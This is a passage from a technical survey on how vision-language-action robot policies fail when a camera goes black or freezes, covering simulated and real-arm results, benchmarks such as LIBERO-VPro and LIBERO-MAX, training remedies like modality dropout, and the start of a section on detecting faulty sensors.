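| Policy | No fault | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with proprioception | 93.1% | 28.9% | 5.8% | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 without | 94.4% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
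| GR00T with proprioception | 98.7% | 51.6% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| GR00T without | 97.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When one camera was blocked or frozen, the policy failed in most episodes even though the second camera still worked. Freezing the image was at least as damaging as blacking it out in every comparison, and disrupting the wrist camera did more harm than disrupting the scene camera. Proprioception made little difference to success when an image was frozen. It helped more when the image was black, because the policy still received the arm's position, with no outdated image to conflict with it.

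Suh and colleagues also recorded what the arm did to its surroundings. They counted an object as disturbed if it was not the target and stayed more than 2 centimetres from its original position. A sustained force meant a contact force above 100 newtons for at least five consecutive steps, or a quarter of a second. For joint speed they used the limits that the arm's manufacturer specifies. These are the results for π0.5 with proprioception in 150 episodes per row, all from one group of tasks, with the fault present from the start:

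| Camera fault | Task completed | Other object disturbed | Sustained force | Joint speed limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Scene frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrist frozen | 0.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

The arm also spent 19.5% of the time touching something other than its target when the wrist camera's image was frozen, compared with 1.4% when the image was black.

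Task success alone may not show the difference between a black camera and a frozen one. GR00T without proprioception completed none of its 150 tasks with a black wrist camera and none with a frozen one. But the sustained force never occurred in the blackout episodes and occurred in 33.3% of the freeze episodes, and a joint exceeded its speed limit in 18% of blackout episodes and 90% of freeze episodes. In a factory, a robot that presses on a fixture can break it or injure someone, which is worse than the production lost when a robot hovers over the bin.

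Part of the measured gap between faulty and fault-free runs arises because successful episodes end early, which leaves a failing robot more time to hit something. This can't explain much of the difference between blackout and freeze, since most episodes fail under both. When Suh and colleagues counted only the first 105 steps, a little over five seconds, π0.5 with proprioception still disturbed other objects in 23.3% of episodes with a frozen wrist image and 2.0% with a black one.

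Success rates can mislead even when every camera works. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) placed up to 12 irrelevant objects around the target in simulated scenes. The VLA π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, completed 47% of the tasks, but only 9.3% without touching any of these objects. Any touch counted as a collision, even a harmless one. To exclude harmless touches, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, count a collision only if an object moves by more than 1 centimetre or turns by more than 0.1 radians, or if the arm presses on furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons.

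### Why a frozen image starts harmlessly

When a camera freezes, its image is still correct at that moment, so the policy starts with the right movement. The error grows only as the arm moves away from its position in the frozen image.

Suppose, as a simplified one-dimensional example, that a policy moves the hand towards a part 30 centimetres away, at a speed equal to 0.5 per second times the distance shown by the camera. With a working camera, the hand slows as it approaches and has 11 centimetres left to go after two seconds. If the image freezes at the start, the measured distance stays at 30 centimetres and the policy keeps commanding 15 centimetres per second. After a quarter of a second, the two hands are only 2 millimetres apart. After two seconds, the hand with the frozen camera reaches the part still moving at 15 centimetres per second, and after four seconds it is 30 centimetres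 past it, unless something has stopped it. The frozen level reading made the PI controller overfill the tank in much the same way, because nothing the controller did could reduce the measured error.

The recorded commands fit this account. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of each movement command with that in a matching fault-free run, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. With a frozen wrist camera, the median for the policies with proprioception was 0.99 or 1.00 during the first second. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds into the episode, it was 0.07 for GR00T and −0.10 for π0.5, so the direction of movement was almost unrelated to that in the fault-free run. With a black wrist camera, the same policies still had values of about 0.75 at that stage. Proprioception played a large part in this, since without it GR00T's value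 was already down to 0.50 in the first second of a wrist blackout.

A blackout also makes the arm move less. The average size of π0.5's movement commands fell from 0.76 to 0.58 when the scene camera went black, but only to 0.71 when it froze. Unlike a black image, a frozen one still shows a clear target to move towards, although it is outdated. The high joint speeds probably also have a mechanical cause. Near the edge of an arm's reach, a small movement of the hand can require a fast rotation of a joint, and an arm that keeps going past its target is likely to end up there.

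The delay also makes a frozen camera hard for a human supervisor to catch in time. The robot appears to work normally for the first second, and by the time its movement looks wrong, the arm may already be pushing against something.

### Faults that begin after the grasp

In a second series of episodes, Suh and colleagues waited until the gripper had closed before disturbing a camera. The scene camera now mattered more than the wrist camera. With proprioception, π0.5 completed 77.3% of tasks when the wrist camera went black and 69.3% when it froze. It completed 66.0% when the scene camera went black, but only 6.7% when that camera froze. GR00T's completion rate also collapsed, to 9.3%, when its scene camera froze.

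The likely reason is that the robot now only has to carry the object to its destination, which the scene camera shows best. A wrist image captured just after the grasp shows the object between the fingers, where it stays while the arm moves. Another test supports this explanation. The researchers gave the policies a current image from one camera and one from ten frames earlier from the other, without letting the arm move, and checked which image the command agreed with. While carrying an object, π0.5 followed the scene camera in about 60% of cases. In the other stages, it mostly followed the wrist camera.

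Once the robot is holding something, a camera blackout can be more dangerous than a freeze. In tests by Suh and colleagues without proprioception, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of episodes after a wrist-camera blackout and 6.7% after a freeze. GR00T dropped it in 42.7% and 6.7%. They counted a drop when both fingers lost contact with a lifted object and it fell more than 5 centimetres within a tenth of a second. A frozen image still shows the object in the gripper, but a blackout removes the only close view of it. Under blackout, the policies also switched more often between commands to open and close the gripper.

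When the models also received proprioception, which includes finger positions, the drop rate after a wrist-camera blackout decreased to 4.0% for π0.5 and 6.7% for GR00T. These rates are still slightly higher than after a freeze, but six and ten drops in 150 episodes per model are too few to establish a difference between the two faults.

### What the policy needs to see

A blackout removes everything in the picture at once. To find out which parts mattered, Suh and colleagues made certain things invisible to one camera in the simulator but left them physically present. For example, the arm could still collide with a bowl that the wrist camera did not show.

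When the scene camera no longer showed the robot, π0.5 completed 13.3% of tasks without proprioception and 50.7% with it. The gripper's palm was the most useful landmark on the robot. With only the palm visible in the scene image, π0.5 completed 75.3% of tasks without proprioception. Hiding the fingers from the wrist camera cut success to 25.3% for π0.5 and 12.7% for GR00T, both without proprioception.

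When the wrist camera stopped showing the objects, success fell to 2.7% for π0.5 and zero for GR00T, with or without proprioception, even though the scene camera still showed every object. Proprioception could not make up for the missing view because joint angles give the position of the robot's hand but not of the part.

The scene image contained that information, but the policies made little use of it at close range. In a further test, the researchers moved the target by 3 centimetres in only one camera's image and measured how far the command shifted towards the new position. When the hand was within 6 centimetres of the target, π0.5 with proprioception made 87% of the full correction if the wrist image had changed and 3% if the scene image had. These policies use the two cameras for different purposes, so one is not necessarily a backup for the other. Training with blacked-out cameras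 can make a policy use the remaining view better, although in some of Suh and colleagues' tests it also increased unwanted contact.

### Trials on a real arm

Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a WidowX, a small research arm, which had to put a black block in a bowl. They ran ten trials for each condition, with the fault present from the start. The policy with proprioception succeeded in all ten trials without a fault, in nine when the scene camera's image was black, and in five when it was frozen. It failed every trial when the wrist camera had either fault. The policy without proprioception failed every trial with a scene-camera fault.

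In two of the nine successful blackout trials, the arm touched something other than the block, which never happened with working cameras. The joint measurements matched the simulation less well. Freezing the camera image did not consistently drive the real arm closer to its joint limits, possibly because its controller clipped large steps and kept the joints within bounds set at least one degree inside those limits. Proprioception still affected the arm's motion even when it could not make the task succeed. With a black wrist camera, the typical smallest distance to the controller's bounds was about 10 degrees (0.167 radians) with proprioception and less than half a degree (0.007 radians) without it.

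### Stale, missing and contradictory images

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) covers more kinds of visual fault and more models, but records only whether the task succeeded. It tests three VLAs and three world-action models, which are policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change. The benchmark has 12 categories of disturbance in four groups:

- degraded images, e.g. a masked object, a masked gripper, a brief blackout or a missing camera
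- stale images, which arrive late, freeze or repeat an earlier recording
- conflicts between the two cameras, or between a model's prediction and reality
- changes to the scene itself, such as a closed drawer or a misleading object

These categories break down into 96 settings, which took about 196,000 simulated episodes to run.

Without a disturbance, the six models succeeded in 92.5% to 98.8% of episodes. Average success fell to between 17% and 35% when one camera's images were stale, and to between 10% and 29% when one view was missing. Brief corruption did much less harm, leaving success at 68% to 86%. Five of the six models suffered more from losing the wrist camera. π0.5, for example, succeeded in 43% of episodes with only the wrist view and 2% with only the scene view. The exception was LaWAM, a world-action model, which succeeded in 1% with only the wrist view and 35% with only the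 scene view. A maintenance plan that gives priority to cleaning the wrist camera would therefore be wrong for a cell that runs LaWAM.

Masking the target object in the image left average success at 81% to 93%, which appears to contradict Suh and colleagues' finding that hiding all objects from the wrist camera reduced it almost to zero. The masks varied in size and timing, so the policies saw part of the target in many of these episodes. The authors suggest another reason, that the policies have partly memorised where things usually are. When *LIBERO-VPro* put a different object in the target's usual place, success fell to 22% for π0.5 and 4% for OpenVLA-OFT. A blocked camera may therefore look less serious in such a test than it would above a bin of jumbled parts, which have no usual place.

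The benchmark also tested one world-action model, LingBot-VA, with every camera image after the first replaced by the model's own prediction, similar to what the Kalman filter in the tank example does when readings stop arriving. LingBot-VA's success rate fell from 97% to 54%, and to 22% on the longest tasks, because each prediction started from the errors of the one before.

The benchmark includes 200 trials on a real Franka Research 3 arm, ten for each combination of model, task and condition. When the scene camera's image was black, π0.5 never completed a pick-and-place task and completed a simpler moving task once. On the WidowX, it had succeeded nine times out of ten with the same fault. The arms, tasks and training data were different, so a good result for one trained copy of π0.5 is weak evidence of how another will perform. Delaying the scene image by one planning cycle reduced π0.5's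 pick-and-place successes from ten to two, but it still succeeded in all ten trials of the moving task.

### Faults that begin in mid-task

A camera in a factory usually fails while the robot is working. In *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded how long each policy needed for a task in a simulated kitchen, then repeated the task and cut off one or more cameras partway through. They counted only scenes that the policy could complete with all its cameras. On pick-and-place tasks, π0.5 still completed an average of 6% of these scenes when it lost the wrist camera 30% of the way through, and 20% when it lost it 60% of the way through. When it lost both wider views instead, it completed 24% after the early loss and 38% after the late one. When it lost every camera, it completed none after the early loss and 9%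 after the late one.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, designed a more general test of sudden changes. It consists of 8,000 pairs of simulated episodes. Both episodes in a pair start from the same state and run through exactly the same actions until the hand comes near a chosen object. One then continues undisturbed, while in the other something changes and stays changed. There are eight kinds of change:

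- the target moves
- its destination moves
- the camera shifts
- the lighting changes
- the colours change
- noise and dark patches cover part of the image
- irrelevant objects appear
- an obstacle appears in the robot's path

Because the history is identical, a difference in outcome is much easier to attribute to the change than in separately run episodes.

The success rates of all 14 policies fell after a change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. SmolVLA had the smallest drop because it completed only 26% of the tasks undisturbed, and it failed more than half of those after the change. Even MolmoAct2, the best policy after a change, failed 21% of the tasks it had completed undisturbed.

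The noise and dark patches are the closest equivalent to a dirty lens. They lowered scores by 17 to 68 percentage points, depending on the policy. One world-action model, Fast-WAM, fell from 43.4% to 0.3%. In a separate test, restoring the images before they reached the policy recovered part of the loss. Changes in lighting were mostly harmless, with the largest drop just under 8 points.

A camera shift is what happens when a forklift knocks the mount. Zhang and colleagues tested three policies with the camera in its original position, with the camera shifted from the start, and with the same shift in mid-task:

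| Policy | Original view | Shifted from the start | Shifted in mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

A later fault did somewhat less harm on average, since the robot had already made progress with a good view. But in 84 cases, a policy failed when the camera shifted mid-task, even though it could complete the task with the camera shifted from the start. A test that introduces every fault before the robot moves would miss these failures.

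Slow reactions explain only part of the losses. These policies plan several actions at a time, so after a change they finish the old plan before taking a new observation. The six policies with detailed records carried out an average of two to seven outdated actions. Zhang and colleagues varied how often four policies took new observations, and in all 18 settings performance still fell by 11 to 23 percentage points after a change. X-VLA did better when it took observations less often.

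A robot may still fail its task after the fault ends. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) locked one of a robot's joints and later released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task afterwards, even though everything was working again. The arm had drifted into positions unlike those it normally passes through. The arm also leaves its usual path when a camera freezes, so a similar effect is likely after the image returns, but the experiment did not test cameras.

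### How far tabletop tests apply to factories

Almost all of these figures come from simulated arms moving household objects on a table or in a kitchen, so the size of the losses can't be carried over to a factory cell. Suh and colleagues trained each of their main policies only once, and a policy retrained on the same data might respond differently to the same fault. Most of the policies are openly available research models, whereas a company may train its policy on one cell for months and add its own check for black frames.

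The physical measures are also approximate. In Suh and colleagues' simulation, the force reading includes the robot pressing against itself and misses any peak between two samples. The simulated joints could also exceed the manufacturer's speed limits, whereas the drives of a real industrial arm would normally limit the speed or stop. None of the tests had a person in the workspace, and LIBERO-MAX did not measure safety, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often a camera fault would injure someone.

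The simulated faults were also simpler than real ones. A worn cable may deliver a mix of good, late and torn frames, and oil mist may cloud both cameras at once, whereas Suh and colleagues always left one camera untouched. In these respects, factory faults could be harder for the policy to handle than the simulated ones.

An outdated image can cause more violent movement than a black one, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to other settings. It appeared in both models, and its explanation does not depend on the table or the objects. The same reasoning applies to a policy that sets a tank's inlet valve from a frozen level reading, but these experiments did not include process plants.

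## Training and adapting policies to work with a sensor missing

Most of the policies in the camera-fault experiments were trained without black or frozen images, and the obvious remedy is to include some. Developers can also leave the training unchanged and instead repair or replace the image, or adjust the policy, while the robot works.

### Random modality dropout

In modality dropout, the training program randomly removes one kind of input so that the policy learns to manage without it. For each training example it draws a mask m, with a 1 for every sensor that stays and a 0 for every sensor it removes. It then adjusts the policy π to lower the average of

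|π(m·o) − a|²

where o is the set of sensor readings and a is the expert's action. The expert's action stays the same when a camera goes black, so the policy has to work it out from the remaining inputs. With this squared error, the best it can do is the average of the expert's actions in all the situations where the remaining sensors give the same readings. If a second camera shows the part, those actions are nearly identical and their average is correct. If no remaining sensor shows the part, the average is a point near the middle of the bin.

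*Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) introduced Sensor Dropout, an early method for training robot controllers to handle missing sensors. Ordinary dropout switches off individual neurons during training, whereas Sensor Dropout switches off all input from one sensor at once. The network also receives a mask showing which sensors are off, so it can tell a missing sensor from one that reads zero. *MV-UMI* (2025) reduces the dropout probability exponentially during training, so that the policy receives mostly complete images by the end.

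One risk is that the policy learns to ignore the unreliable sensor even when it works. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023), a simulated walking policy trained with noise on one sensor learned to disregard it, which did no harm because that sensor carried little information. Ignoring a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its view, is more harmful. Depth cameras leave holes in the image where they can't measure distance, for example on shiny metal. In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) measured the holes in images from a real wrist camera and reproduced them in simulation. They trained policies to pick up a cube, with eight training runs for each of three image encoders.

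Adding complete depth images to colour images raised success by about 10 percentage points. When holes covered about 16% of the wrist camera's depth image, the benefit disappeared. To find out why, Rasool and colleagues blanked the depth input of the trained policies and measured how much success fell. Policies trained on complete depth images lost 35 to 52 percentage points, while those trained on images with holes lost only 3 to 18. The policies trained with holes had largely stopped using depth, although about five sixths of each wrist depth image was still good.

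The policies also received a validity mask that marked each missing pixel, and this mask turned out to be part of the problem. When the researchers filled the holes with the nearest valid distance and marked them as valid, most of the benefit returned. Training only on complete depth did not solve the problem. Those policies lost performance when holes appeared later, and some did worse than policies that had never had depth.

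### Targeted Modality Dropout

Random dropout does not account for which input the policy relies on most. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) measure which input that is during training and remove it. Their policy is a VLA that takes camera images, a written instruction and motor currents, which reveal contact forces.

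The measurement uses attention, the mechanism by which many neural networks combine their inputs. The network divides the inputs into small units called tokens and gives each token a weight when it computes an action. Shikada and colleagues average these weights over all layers of the part that generates actions. The dependence on modality m is its share of the total:

p(m) = (attention on the tokens of m) / (attention on all tokens)

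Each training step then works as follows:

1. The program looks up which modality had the largest p in the previous step.
2. For each training example, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the dropout probability ρ, it sets all tokens of that modality to zero.
3. It runs the policy on the masked examples and measures p again.
4. It adjusts the policy to lower L = L(task) − λ·H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(m)·ln p(m) and λ is 0.001.

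L(task) is the ordinary imitation error. H is the entropy of the three shares. It is highest, at about 1.10, when each share is one third, so the last term rewards the policy for spreading its attention evenly. The dropout probability starts at zero, reaches 0.6 at step 60,000 and falls back to zero between steps 240,000 and 300,000, so the policy finishes training with all sensors present.

The test used a real two-armed robot with three cameras and six tasks, with five trials of each task under each condition. To simulate vision loss, the researchers blanked all three cameras with a probability of 10% each time the policy planned a new series of movements. The baseline had ordinary training. They tested random dropout only with working cameras because it failed most tasks even then.

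| Task (successes out of 5) | Baseline, cameras working | Baseline, vision loss | Targeted, cameras working | Targeted, vision loss | Random, cameras working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand up a bottle | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Throw away paper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
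| Total out of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

The baseline's fall from 14 successes to 2 is too large to attribute to chance. The results for single tasks are much less certain. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%, and a robot is unlikely to get better at pulling out a plug when its cameras fail. The zipper result may show a real drawback of the targeted policy. With every camera working, the policy never grasped the pull tab, which requires precise vision, but Shikada and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause.

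Losing vision also made the arm jerk. When a plan made without images arrived, the baseline's commands changed 3.1 times as much from one step to the next as with a normal plan. With targeted dropout, the ratio was 2.3.

The comparison with random dropout doesn't show that choosing which input to drop made the difference, because the random version also lacked the entropy term. That term had already balanced the three shares of attention before dropout began, at 0.37 for vision, 0.34 for motor currents and 0.29 for language. During dropout, the targeted method chose vision in 51% of steps, so at the peak it removed the images from about 31% of examples, compared with 20% for the random method. Seeing fewer images therefore doesn't explain the random method's failure. The random method removed the instruction from 20% of examples, compared with 3% for the targeted method, which may have contributed.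 At the end of training, 95% of the random method's attention was back on vision.

The outages were also short. Each plan had a 10% chance of an outage, so nine out of ten outages ended after a single plan. Shikada and colleagues did not test a camera that stays dark.

### Training with one black camera

Suh and colleagues did test lasting faults. They retrained π0.5 with one camera image replaced by a black frame in 20% of the training examples. They blacked out only the scene camera in one version, only the wrist camera in another, and each camera in 10% of the examples in a third. The table shows the share of simulated tasks in one group that the policies completed with proprioception when the fault was present from the start.

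| Blacked out in training | No fault | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 22.0% | 2.7% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera | 94.7% | 94.0% | 53.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera | 93.3% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 30.0% |
| Either camera | 94.3% | 85.7% | 12.7% | 68.3% | 8.7% |

Blackout training worked well for the fault used in training and did not reduce performance when the cameras were working. It did not help with a fault in the other camera. It helped partly with freezing, although the policies had seen no frozen images. A policy that has learned to do without the scene camera probably relies less on the scene image, whatever it shows. This would also explain why the third version coped worse with a frozen camera, since it had to keep using both. GR00T recovered from blackouts in a similar way, but no version of its training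 raised success with a frozen wrist camera above 6%.

Training with frozen camera images was less successful. In one experiment, the researchers gave a trained π0.5 older images from one camera during 4,000 further training updates. Its success rate rose from 0% to 7.3% with a frozen scene camera and stayed at 0% with a frozen wrist camera. In a shorter test with a less capable policy, they added an input indicating whether each image was current. The success rate with a frozen wrist camera was 10% with this input and 2% without it, a difference of four episodes out of 50.

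Higher success did not always mean safer movement. Without proprioception, wrist-blackout training raised success with a black wrist camera from 0% to 56%, but the share of time the arm spent touching something other than its target also rose, from 0.4% to 3.5%. With working cameras, that share was 2.3%. The policy without blackout training had made little unwanted contact partly because it did little at all. When the wrist camera froze instead, the same training reduced excessive joint speeds from 2.9% of steps to 0.4% but raised unwanted contact from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the robot still completed no tasks.

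In other cases, both improved. A frozen scene camera led the arm to disturb another object in 25.3% of episodes. Scene-blackout training with proprioception cut this to 6.0%, compared with a normal rate of 1.3%.

Suh and colleagues also examined how blackout training changed the policy internally. The trained policy gave more attention to the working camera. But forcing a policy without blackout training to divide its attention in the same proportions only raised its success with a black scene camera from 22.0% to 26.7%, far below the trained policy's 94.7%. Copying the trained policy's language-and-vision backbone into the other policy raised success to 90.0%, whereas copying only the image encoder gave 38.0%. The ability to cope with a lost camera therefore seems to lie mainly in how the network combines its inputs. The results also cast some doubt on targeted dropout's use of attention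 shares to measure how much a policy depends on each input.

### Replacing the faulty image with an average one

Retraining a large policy takes time, so Suh and colleagues also tried a repair that leaves it unchanged. The image encoder turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers computed the average embedding of every patch over a set of good images:

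h̄(c,p) = (1/N)·Σ h(c,p)(image i)

for camera c and patch p, with N = 2,550 images for π0.5. When a camera delivers an all-black image or exactly repeats the previous one, the program substitutes these averages. The policy then receives something that resembles a normal image statistically but shows no particular scene.

For π0.5 with proprioception and a frozen scene camera, success rose from 6% to 68%, and the arm disturbed other objects less often. With a black scene camera, success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of episodes with a disturbed object also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image suppresses movement, while the policy may treat the average as a valid view and act on it. In a factory cell, an arm that hesitates and fails might be preferable to one that succeeds more often but also disturbs other objects more often.

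The repair was least useful for the wrist camera. It did not change the success rate when the wrist image went black at the start of the task. When the camera failed after the grasp, the repair lowered success from 76.7% to 50.7% for a blackout and from 68.7% to 47.3% for a freeze. A wrist image that froze just after the grasp is still mostly correct, so replacing it discards good information. The repair helped GR00T when its scene camera froze but made it perform worse when that camera went black.

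### Restoring a damaged image

A camera with droplets on its lens still captures part of the scene, and software can try to reconstruct the rest. In LIBERO-MAX, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 300 episodes in which noise and dark patches appeared mid-task. A quality check examined each image before it reached the policy, X-VLA, and if necessary removed noise and filled in damaged areas from their surroundings. The check had no undamaged image for comparison and no signal that a fault had occurred.

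Restoration raised success after the fault from 40.7% to 47.7%. It turned 33 failed episodes into successes and 12 successes into failures. Without the mid-task fault, the policy completed about 67% of episodes, so restoration recovered roughly a quarter of the loss. Restoring every image without a check worked about as well, at 47.3%. Filling in a patch from its surroundings can produce a plausible piece of table, but if the patch covered the part itself, the restored image may show bare table where the part should be.

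### Adapting during the task

*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes SALT (Self-supervised Adaptation from Leftover Trajectories), which changes the policy while the robot is working. SALT relies on the fact that many policies plan further ahead than they act. The small VLA SmolVLA, for example, plans 50 movements, carries out 8, takes a new image and plans another 50. The 42 unused movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 42 of the new one.

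If fog covers the image between the two plans, the old plan still reflects a clear view. SALT uses its leftover movements as a correction:

1. A gate compares the features of each new image with those of the one before. If they change much more than in normal operation, adaptation starts and continues until the end of the task.
2. SALT adjusts the policy in five small steps so that its plan from the damaged image comes closer to the leftover movements. It changes only 2,560 scaling factors in SmolVLA, each within narrow limits.
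3. The adjusted policy makes a new plan, the robot carries out the beginning of it, and the rest becomes the target for the next correction.

The policy returns to its original state before the next task. In simulation, the researchers applied four kinds of blur and artificial fog to both cameras, beginning 30% to 70% of the way through the task. Average success rose from 43.9% to 53.2% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 66.0% for GR00T N1.7, while success with clear images changed by at most one percentage point. Training on leftovers from another episode did not help, and neither did training the policy on its own new plan. The corrections also had to accumulate, since success was only 45.0% when SALT discarded them after each plan.

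The researchers tested SALT on a real arm by switching off the lights or putting a mesh over the overhead camera. With the mesh in place, the robot completed 14 of 60 trials using SALT and 6 without it. Across the two faults, the average score for partly completed tasks was 0.62 with SALT and 0.51 without it.

SALT depends on a good plan from before the fault. When the images were damaged from the start, the policy completed 32.9% of tasks with SALT and 32.5% without it. Even a good plan becomes useless if someone moves the part. The gate is unreliable for some faults, and with GR00T it never reacted in 246 of 1,000 damaged episodes. Since it responds only to unusually large changes between images, a frozen camera would not trigger it. Each correction also makes the arm wait longer for its next plan. On a data-centre graphics processor, planning with SmolVLA took 559 milliseconds with an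 update and 135 without adaptation.

### Retrieving a similar demonstration

Another approach, RL4IL, replaces the policy with a library of recorded demonstrations (Ismkhan and Bouchahcia, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning*). Fixed encoders turn each demonstration's two camera views and written instruction into three lists of 512 numbers.

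If a camera is missing at the start of a task, the program searches the library for demonstrations with a similar instruction and a similar view from the remaining camera. A small network, trained by reinforcement learning, ranks these demonstrations by how well their recordings are likely to match the missing view. A second network combines the top 32 into an estimate of that view. The program then uses the estimate, the remaining camera view and the instruction in a similar search to select movements, which the robot replays without using further images.

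In three groups of simulated tasks with one camera missing, RL4IL had completion rates between 44% and 73%. The best competing method in the comparison reached at most 29.5%, and an imitation policy with modality dropout reached at most 4%. After blackout training for the missing camera, Suh and colleagues' π0.5 completed 94.0% without the scene camera and 73.3% without the wrist camera, compared with 54% and 44% for RL4IL on the same group of tasks. The models and test conditions differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the 4% rate reflects that particular policy more than modality dropout in general.

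A camera fault in the middle of the task doesn't affect a robot that is replaying a recording, but the robot also can't react to anything else the cameras might show, such as a part that slips or a hand that enters the cell.

### Memory and learned weighting

A Kalman filter weights each measurement according to its assumed noise. A policy can learn such weights instead, and if it has memory, it can judge a sensor by whether its earlier readings proved right. The best-known example is a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged walking robot, presented in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022). ANYmal maps the terrain with depth cameras or a laser scanner and also senses it through its legs.

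They trained it in two stages, both in simulation. A "teacher" policy learned to walk by reinforcement learning with perfect knowledge of the terrain. A "student" then learned to copy the teacher's actions from proprioception and a terrain map with noise, offsets and gaps. The student contains a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past inputs from one step to the next. Its estimate of the situation, which Miki and colleagues call the belief state, is

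b = g(s) + α·e, with α = σ(k(s))

where s is the network's summary of present and past inputs, e contains the features of the terrain map, and g and k are small trained networks. The function σ keeps each weight in α between 0 and 1. When α is near zero, the map has almost no direct influence and the robot walks by feel. No engineer sets a threshold for this. The weights result from training on maps that were sometimes wrong.

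In one test, the robot prepared to step onto a foam block that looked solid. When its foot sank in, the controller revised its estimate of the ground. On a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike, the robot walked for 78 minutes without falling, although its map sometimes showed branches and plants as obstacles. An earlier controller without a terrain map often got stuck at 20-centimetre steps, while the new one reliably climbed 30.5-centimetre steps and walked twice as fast on flat ground, at 1.2 metres per second. A policy that falls back on touch when its map fails can therefore keep moving, but it is less able to anticipate the terrain ahead.

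Later work applies the idea to other sensors. *Beyond Egocentric Limits* (2025) gives a four-legged robot a second depth view from a remote camera and randomly drops that signal during training. When the signal disappeared as the robot stepped down from a ledge, the policy trained this way relied on the robot's own camera and descended safely. *Beyond Fixed Visual History* (2026) uses the robot's recent movements to help weight each part of a stored series of depth images, because an image from half a second ago is more outdated for a fast robot than for a slow one. The controller completed 23 of 25 trials on a real Unitree B2 robot, but the trials tested difficult terrain, not failed cameras.

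*Blind Dexterity* (2026) permanently removes the inertial measurement unit, which humanoid robots normally use to sense tilt and rotation. A policy without the unit learned to walk and recover from pushes using its joint encoders, although a version with the unit was steadier. A third version, which lacked both the unit and a record of its previous commands, failed to recover from pushes, probably because a policy needs those commands to estimate the force of a push from the difference between a joint's commanded and actual positions.

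### Information that no remaining sensor carries

Whether training can make up for a lost camera depends on whether the remaining inputs determine the missing quantity, a condition like observability for the virtual sensor. Walking robots can manage without vision because their feet touch the ground that the camera would have shown, but a gripper above a bin gets no information from touch until it reaches the objects inside.

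When a policy fails without a sensor it was trained to use, its other sensors may still provide enough information for the task. π0.5 almost always failed when Suh and colleagues hid the objects from its wrist camera, but after blackout training it completed 73.3% of tasks with no wrist image. Presumably it had learned to use the scene camera for the grasp.

When the remaining sensors can't supply the missing information, the average that a policy learns from modality dropout is only a guess. Suppose a part can lie anywhere in a bin of 30 by 40 centimetres and the only camera returns a black image. The guess with the smallest average squared error is the centre of the bin, which is typically off by 14 centimetres. If the gripper has to be within 1 centimetre of the part, it will succeed about once in 380 attempts. More training can't improve on this, because every position of the part produces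 the same black image and the same joint angles. Picking a random plausible position instead of the average does no better.

Simulated tabletop tasks can hide this limit. RL4IL completed up to 73% of them by replaying a recording with no visual feedback, which is possible only if objects start in nearly the same places each time. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) reports similar insensitivity in another simulator, where its policy succeeded in 48.4% of runs on five hard tasks when the probability of missing observations was 35%, and in 46.2% when it was 70%. Some of the recovery after blackout training may also come from memorized positions.

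A policy with memory could still use the images it received before the camera failed. When picking parts from the bin, these might be enough for one more grasp. Lifting that part out makes the others slide, so the remembered images no longer show where they are.

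## Detecting a faulty sensor

A virtual sensor, an average image or a switch to a fallback is useful only after the fault has been identified. Sometimes the instrument detects its own fault. Otherwise the control system has to find it, either from the signal alone or by comparing the signal with other information about the plant.

### Instruments that signal their own faults

A broken wire drops a 4-to-20-milliampere signal to zero, which a simple check can catch. A transmitter with a microprocessor can also signal an internal fault by setting the current to a value that no measurement would produce. The limits for measurements and fault signals come from NE 43, a recommendation by NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries. According to Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information*, in the 2003 edition a current between 3.8 and 20.5 milliamperes counts as a measurement,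 while 3.6 or less, or 21 or more, signals a failure.

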